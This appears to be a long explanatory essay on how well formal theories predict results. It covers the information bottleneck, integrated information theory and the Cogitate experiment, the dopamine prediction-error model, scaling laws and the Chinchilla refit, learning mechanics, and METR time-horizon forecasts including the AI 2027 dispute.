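Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and about the correct output during training. Both quantities increased in a short fitting phase, then the information about the input slowly fell in a much longer compression phase. They argued that this compression helps explain why deep networks work on new examples. They attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random samples of the training data.

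Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, reran the original code and got the same result. They then changed the activation function, which turns the weighted sum of a unit's inputs into its output, from tanh to the more widely used ReLU. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, while ReLU outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. With ReLU, the compression phase disappeared, yet the networks still generalised well. They also found compression in tanh networks trained on the whole data set at every step, so random sampling could not be its cause.

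The way researchers measure mutual information explains this. In a network without noise, the input determines the activations. If each of N equally likely inputs produces different activations, the activations identify the input exactly, and I(X; T) stays at log₂ N throughout training. Researchers get a number that changes by sorting the activations into bins and treating everything in one bin as the same.

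Suppose four equally likely inputs produce the sums 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 in a unit. Tanh turns these into about 0.20, 0.46, 0.66 and 0.83. With bins 0.1 wide, the four values fall into separate bins and carry 2 bits. If training makes the weights ten times as large, the sums become 2, 5, 8 and 12, and tanh gives 0.96 and three values above 0.999. All four share the top bin, so the measured information is zero. It would be 0.81 bits with bins 0.01 wide, and still 2 bits with extremely narrow bins. ReLU leaves the sums at 2, 5, 8 and 12, which fall into separate bins at all of these widths.

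Tanh is reversible, so applying it cannot destroy information, whereas ReLU destroys some whenever it turns different negative sums into zero. Yet the binned measure showed compression with tanh and none with ReLU. The measured compression came from activations bunching together near the ends of the tanh curve. This bunching does happen in the network, but the number of bits of compression measured depends on the bins.

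Adding noise to each layer makes the mutual information well defined, because noise can make nearby activations hard to tell apart. Its value then depends on how much noise the researcher adds. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used such a method and found no clear large-scale compression phase. The number of phases seemed to vary from layer to layer.

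Defenders replied that better estimates reveal compression in ReLU networks too. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Gabrié and colleagues that found compression with ReLU when the input mixed relevant and irrelevant information. It also cites later work that found both phases in a larger image classifier. So compression can occur without tanh, but whether it appears depends on the task, the network and the estimator.

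A weaker version of the theory has fared better. Saxe and colleagues found that networks do discard information about parts of the input irrelevant to the task. They do so while fitting the data, not in a later phase, and their total information about the input may keep rising.

The theory remains in use. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) accepts the two phases and compares their timing with that of grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats the training of language models as lossy compression, though it acknowledges research finding that generalisation does not always require compression. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) redefines the theory using synergy, the extra predictive power of inputs taken together, and finds clear compression phases where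 the original version does not. Its authors knew where the original had failed, so finding compression there is less convincing than a correct prediction about networks nobody had yet examined, although the new definition may well be better.

### What phi is meant to measure

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, claims that consciousness is identical to integrated information. *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying* (2019) quotes Tononi's definition of integrated information as the information a system generates "above and beyond the information generated by its parts". The amount of integrated information, called phi, is supposed to give the system's level of consciousness.

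*Superficial Consciousness Hypothesis for Autoregressive Transformers* (2024) gives a practical estimate based on mutual information. One cuts a system S into parts A and B and calculates

φ = I(S before; S now) − I(A before; A now) − I(B before; B now).

Two switches have four equally likely joint settings. If each switch copies the other's last setting, the pair's past determines its present and so carries 2 bits of information about it. Neither switch's own past carries any information about its own present, so φ is 2 bits. If each switch instead keeps its own last setting, the pair's past still carries 2 bits, but the switches taken separately also account for 2 bits, so φ is zero. In larger systems, φ is calculated for the split that loses the least information, because a system that can be split without loss is not really one system.

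Tononi's own measure is more demanding because it depends on the system's current state and on what the units cause, not only on how their states are correlated. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) notes that researchers had developed the measure mainly on small systems of logical operations. One reason is that the number of possible cuts grows rapidly with the number of units. Ten units can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, and a hundred units in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways.

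Because phi depends on physical causes, two machines can give identical answers but differ in consciousness. A system in which signals only travel forward has a phi of zero. Tononi and Christof Koch have argued that a conventional computer, in which each transistor directly affects only a few others, would have almost no consciousness even while simulating an entire human brain. Hardware with brain-like connections might be conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher phi than a brain, although it does nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this consequence. The grid's behaviour could not settle their disagreement, because the theory does not connect consciousness to behaviour.

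### The Cogitate experiment

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supporters of the two rival theories designed with neutral researchers, as the Cogitate Consortium. Both sides registered their predictions and the criteria for failure beforehand, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. Global workspace theory, whose best-known advocate is Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it widely. This "ignition" is supposed to involve the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

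The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and watched for rare targets. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted in their brains. All the pictures were easy to see, so a failed prediction could not be blamed on a weak stimulus.

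| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Mainly at the back | In the prefrontal cortex too | Category in both places; orientation clear only at the back |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Prefrontal bursts when it appears and disappears | Lasting activity at some sites at the back; a prefrontal burst only when it appears |
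| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Prefrontal and visual category areas, briefly | Neither prediction held on the registered measure |

In the patients with implanted electrodes, a classifier could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the brain, and with about 70% accuracy using activity in the prefrontal cortex. It could also tell which way a face was turned using activity at the back of the brain, but not in the prefrontal cortex. With MEG, prefrontal accuracy for face direction was 35%, where guessing would give 33%, and even that small difference might have come from signals that leaked from other areas.

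Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. This passed the agreed test. However, information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, while people could still see which way the face was turned. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the two bursts that workspace theory predicted. A less restricted search found one electrode with two bursts, but they came earlier than predicted.

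Areas at the back of the brain showed synchrony only briefly, and at lower frequencies than integrated information theory predicted. Ferrante and colleagues considered this the most direct challenge to the theory. For workspace theory, they gave most weight to the absence of a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when pictures disappeared, since the region had responded strongly when the same pictures appeared. A different measure of connectivity, which they had not registered for this test, fitted workspace theory better, but they declined to name a winner.

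Tononi's side saw the first two results as support for the claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. They accepted that the third prediction had failed, but suggested that synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, or that the electrodes had missed it. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the final analysis included electrodes without sustained activity. Ferrante and colleagues had found similar results using only electrodes that responded to the pictures, but this was a looser condition than Tononi's side wanted.

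Dehaene emphasised that the prefrontal cortex had responded to the pictures even when they were irrelevant to the task. He also objected that any physiologist would expect visual areas to stay active while a picture is in view, and that the experiment had not tested phi.

The objection about phi is correct, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly. The predictions about the back of the brain came from a conjecture that its dense, grid-like connections favour a high phi. If the predictions fail, a theorist can change the assumptions about anatomy or frequency and keep the equations, much as neuroscientists can replace a particular model and keep the free energy principle. Other theories also predict lasting activity at the back of the brain without using phi, so that successful prediction does little to support the mathematics.

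A new experiment may at least settle the question about electrodes. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from early visual areas much more thoroughly than in humans.

### The charge of pseudoscience

The consortium announced its first results in June 2023. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes that year as a low point in an often acrimonious debate. The signatories complained that the press had presented the theory as well tested when the experiment had tested only peripheral predictions. They also objected to the theory's implications, such as consciousness in very simple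 systems. Many of the critics repeated the charge of pseudoscience in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, and Tononi and colleagues replied there that the critics were defending a rival paradigm.

The critics are right that nobody has tested the identity between phi and consciousness. But "pseudoscience" is a poor description of work by researchers who specified in advance what would count against their theory, let neutral teams do the analysis, and admitted that one of their central predictions had failed. The theory contains a testable conjecture about the brain and an untested equation, and evidence for the conjecture lends little support to the equation. Strange implications don't make a theory unscientific, though they are a good reason to demand strong evidence.

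### Phi in language models

Several researchers have applied the theory's measures to language models anyway. In 2025 Jingkai Li calculated them from the internal representations of models answering questions about other people's beliefs, and found no statistically significant signs of consciousness. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) replaces phi, which would take far too much computation, with a simpler score for each output token, and trains a model to raise that score. The paper states that a model with these features need not be conscious.

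Estimates of mutual information between a model's successive activations have the same problem as the bottleneck measurements. Each step of the model's calculation is deterministic, so the estimate depends on the researcher's choices, such as bins or noise. More fundamentally, activations are numbers in a program, while Tononi's theory concerns the physical parts of the machine that runs it. The same model could run on two kinds of chip with identical activations and, according to the theory, different values of phi. So even if the theory were true, these estimates would not show whether the model was conscious.

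## Formal models that made predictions in advance

The temporal-difference model of dopamine is one of the clearest examples of a formal theory of learning that predicted results in advance. It is easier to test than integrated information theory because neuroscientists can compare its central quantity with the firing of single neurons.

### Dopamine and the missing juice

The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s for programs that learn from delayed rewards. The learner gives each moment a value V, the total reward it expects from then on. As it passes from one moment to the next, it calculates a prediction error,

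δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward it receives on the way and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. It then adds a fraction of δ to V(now). The dopamine model proposes that certain neurons in the midbrain report δ, by firing above their usual rate when it is positive and below it when it is negative.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows it. A monkey has learned this fully, and γ is 1.

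| Event | r | V(next) | V(now) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Monkey waits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Juice arrives on time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The neurons should therefore fire a burst when the light appears, not respond to the expected juice, and pause if the juice doesn't come. If the learner updates a value by adding a tenth of δ, the missing juice also lowers the value of the moment before the juice was due from 1 to 0.9.

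Wolfram Schultz's group had recorded all three patterns in monkeys by 1993. Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski published their full model in 1996, and Montague and Dayan published a paper with Schultz in *Science* the next year. The pause was therefore already in the data, although textbooks often present it as the model's major prediction. The model's match to the pause is still better evidence than an ordinary fit, because Sutton and Barto had not designed the equation to describe dopamine neurons.

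Stronger tests came later. In 2001 Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz taught monkeys that one picture, A, meant juice. They then showed A together with a new picture, X, and gave juice as before. Since A already predicts the juice, δ is zero and X should gain no value. They also showed another new picture, Y, beside one that had never meant juice, and then gave juice, so Y should gain value. Dopamine neurons later responded to Y but hardly at all to X, although juice had followed both equally often. In 2003 Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz varied the probability p of juice. The model predicts an error of p at the cue and 1 − p when the juice arrives, and the neurons' responses rose and fell accordingly. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons at the moment of a fully expected reward. The rats then learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored, which suggests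 that the signal causes learning.

The simplest version of the model also predicted that when juice came early, dopamine neurons would fire a burst immediately and pause at the usual delivery time. Hollerman and Schultz reported the burst in 1998 but found no pause, so theorists had to change how the model represents time, though they kept the equation for δ.

### Two laws for the same loss

Developers of language models use equations to predict a model's loss, or average prediction error, before they pay for training. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed

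L = [A_N / N^(α_N/α_D) + A_D / D]^(α_D),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other symbols are constants fitted to small training runs. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind replaced this with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other terms are the loss added by using a finite model and finite data.

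For a tenfold increase in computing power, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much computing power as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Under the formula, with later estimates of the constants, Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its prediction error and its limited data adds 0.13, for a total of 0.18. Chinchilla's size and data each add about 0.08, for a total of 0.16. As the formula implies, Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, and it also beat Gopher on most benchmarks.

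*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) summarises two explanations of the disagreement. Porian and colleagues traced it to the computing cost of the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and whether researchers tuned the optimizer separately for each model size. Pearce and Song attributed much of it to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the token vectors out of N, which distorts the trend because those vectors make up a large share of a small model. In both explanations, a power law fitted the runs well, but measurement choices skewed the advice drawn from it. The 2025 paper also varied the details of the 2022 analysis and found its guidance robust to those changes.

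### Error bars fifty times too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their law in three ways. The third, fitting the formula directly, implied that the best model size grows as compute to the power a, with a between 0.454 and 0.455.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. They estimated *a* at 0.513, with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had done a little over 400.

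One of the 2022 paper's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. This made the values so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. It also stopped early on each of the resampled data sets used to compute the error bars, so the estimates barely varied and looked very precise. The paper also printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical data set.

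The mistake had practical consequences, because the published constants imply that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20. The refitted constants imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods, so the reanalysis strengthened the law. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) read the points from the original figure at full precision and got an interval about 0.045 wide, so the correction did not come from careless tracing.

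### How well the laws predict loss

In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a similar test on networks for particle physics. The researchers fitted a scaling law, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times the compute of any model used in the fit. All five came within 1% of the predicted loss.

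The choice of formula matters when extrapolating this far. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for Delphi, a set of language models whose seven largest runs used up to 333 times the compute of the runs available for fitting. The Delphi team's forecast missed by 0.018 on average, while the standard 2022 formula missed by 0.149. *Skaling* (2026) presents a formula that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 formulas. On 112 high-compute runs held out from an existing collection, its average error was 0.6%, about a quarter of the 2022 formula's. This is a weaker test than Delphi's because researchers working with existing runs can try several formulas.

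A 1% error in the loss can also correspond to a large error in compute. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks only as compute to the power −0.18, so lowering it from 0.16 to 0.14, a 1% change in the total, takes about twice the compute. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the usual procedure. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute, the fits disagreed about the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. Some of that spread arose because the usual procedure had missed the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still disagreed by a factor of 75. Stated error bars don't reliably reflect this uncertainty. In a simulation in *Conformalized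 Scaling Laws*, standard 95% intervals had a joint coverage of only 61% at scales beyond the fitted range.

### From loss to abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's abilities less well than its loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance varies with loss. The relationship was close to linear, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. Some of the exceptions are "emergent" abilities, where performance jumps suddenly. Better scoring only partly removes these jumps.

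One reason is that the loss averages over every kind of token. A model could get much better at arithmetic while its loss hardly changed, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more encouraging result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with equal loss have similar abilities even if they differ in size or architecture, as long as they learned from the same data. Developers often change their data, though, which limits how much this result helps them.

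### The case for a mechanics of learning

Nobody can yet calculate the exponents of a scaling law from a description of the data and the network. Simon and colleagues list this among their open problems and compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used long before Newton explained them. In April 2026 they argued that an explanation is coming as part of a theory they call learning mechanics.

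They point to five lines of work:

- simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly
- limits, such as infinite width, in which large networks become simpler
- empirical regularities, such as scaling laws
- theories of hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training
- patterns that recur across different networks and data sets

By their standards, the theory should be mathematical and predictive, with clearly stated limits. It should also start from first principles, cover training, representations and final weights together, be simple enough to give insight, and help engineers.

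The best example is a prediction about the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose a unit adds up signals of size 1 from n units below it. Its initial weights are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the sum grows only in proportion to √n. A training step moves the weights in a coordinated way, so its effects on the sum add up and grow in proportion to n.

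At width 100, random weights of about 0.1 give a sum of about 1, and a step that moves each weight by 0.001 changes the sum by 0.1. At width 10,000, the initial weights have to be about 0.01 to keep the sum near 1, and the same step would change it by 10. The step has to be 100 times smaller to change the sum by 0.1 again. For optimizers such as Adam, whose steps are roughly a fixed size, the learning rate in these layers should therefore be inversely proportional to width. Once developers build such rules into a network, the best setting for a narrow model should also suit a wide one.

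Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022. The best learning rate fell as transformers got wider under the usual rules, but hardly changed under the new ones. They also tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. As Simon and colleagues acknowledge, the theory describes the limit of infinite width and does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at ordinary widths.

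In other successes, the experiments came before the theory. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that when a network trains on all its data at every step, the steepest curvature of its error surface rises and then hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Textbooks already gave 2/η as the limit for stable training. In a valley with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs, so once s exceeds 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time. That calculation implies that training should blow up, and theorists did not work out why the curvature hovers instead until after the experiments. Their later equations closely predict the path of the weights.

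Critics of learning mechanics think the theory mostly explains what experimenters already knew and has had great trouble connecting with frontier language models. They accept hyperparameter transfer as an exception, but point out that developers could find the same rules by experiment or from a toy calculation. One critic took the lack of connection to frontier models as a sign that theorists should study the structure of the data.

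Simon and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They expect a theory of whole language models to take a long time, and in the meantime hope for "local theories" of the parts that engineers can use separately. They agree that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of how networks learn from it. The transfer result is good evidence that the hope for local theories is reasonable. It gives much less support to the prediction in their title, because a rule for setting one number can be right even if no general theory ever follows.

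### How long a task AI can finish

Forecasters of AI progress have also fitted curves, usually with less data. Many rely on METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed to measure a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR times human experts on each task and fits a curve of the form

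p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks.

The first version used 170 tasks, mostly in software, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed a larger set of 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Equal steps on METR's graph, such as these two tenfold increases, therefore need not represent equal progress.

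*How to game the METR plot* notes that the data also included only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole analysis. The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

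### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. One of the curves in their timeline model was superexponential, with each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. That June the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model that focused mainly on the shape of this curve.

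If the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50 months. A model with a 1-hour horizon would reach 1,000 hours in about 33 months. A model with a 1-second horizon would take about 45 months, only a year longer, whereas with steady five-month doublings it would be nearly five years behind. The forecast date therefore depends heavily on the assumed 10% and very little on how capable AI is today. Titotal also objected that the curve matched the earlier data badly when extended backwards. METR's own comparison, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, favoured a plain exponential over a hyperbola, another curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

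*AI 2027* accepted some of the criticisms and revised its model, but kept the accelerating curve as a serious possibility. An AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so if one ever arrives, the trend must at some point outrun any exponential. It also suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. These are fair reasons to expect acceleration eventually, but they don't show that it had begun by 2025 or that 10% was the right figure.

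The next results fell below the curve. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only about 25 minutes. A commenter in the thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the superexponential line required an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of the year. No model METR measured came close. The trend was still speeding up, however. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

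### What had happened by late 2026

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

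Going from GPT-5's horizon to 40 hours takes about 4.1 doublings. At the historical rate of 210 days per doubling, AI would have reached 40 hours in December 2027, and at the 2025 rate of 135 days, in February 2027. Both forecasts were too slow. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40, and by March judged this much too conservative. This error was common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) had underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

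Doubling times of 210, 185, 135 and about 110 days could reflect either acceleration or a steady trend that became steeper once, around 2024. METR also added longer and more open-ended tasks in the update, which may have affected the figures. The two curves differ mainly in ranges that nobody has measured yet, as did the formulas that exactly fitted the same four test scores.

The time horizon also mostly covers work that a program can check. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

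In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and they raised this to about 75% in July. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) saw "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from horizons. Nobody knew what horizon, if any finite one, would amount to automated coding, and people still disagreed about the shape of the curve. The three began to use estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers instead.

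METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, reached five months earlier than in the original scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

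They responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. This is a legitimate way to update a model, but the model had given the new estimate such a low probability that there is also reason to doubt the model, including the futures they kept. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and all the authors now think such an AI will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.
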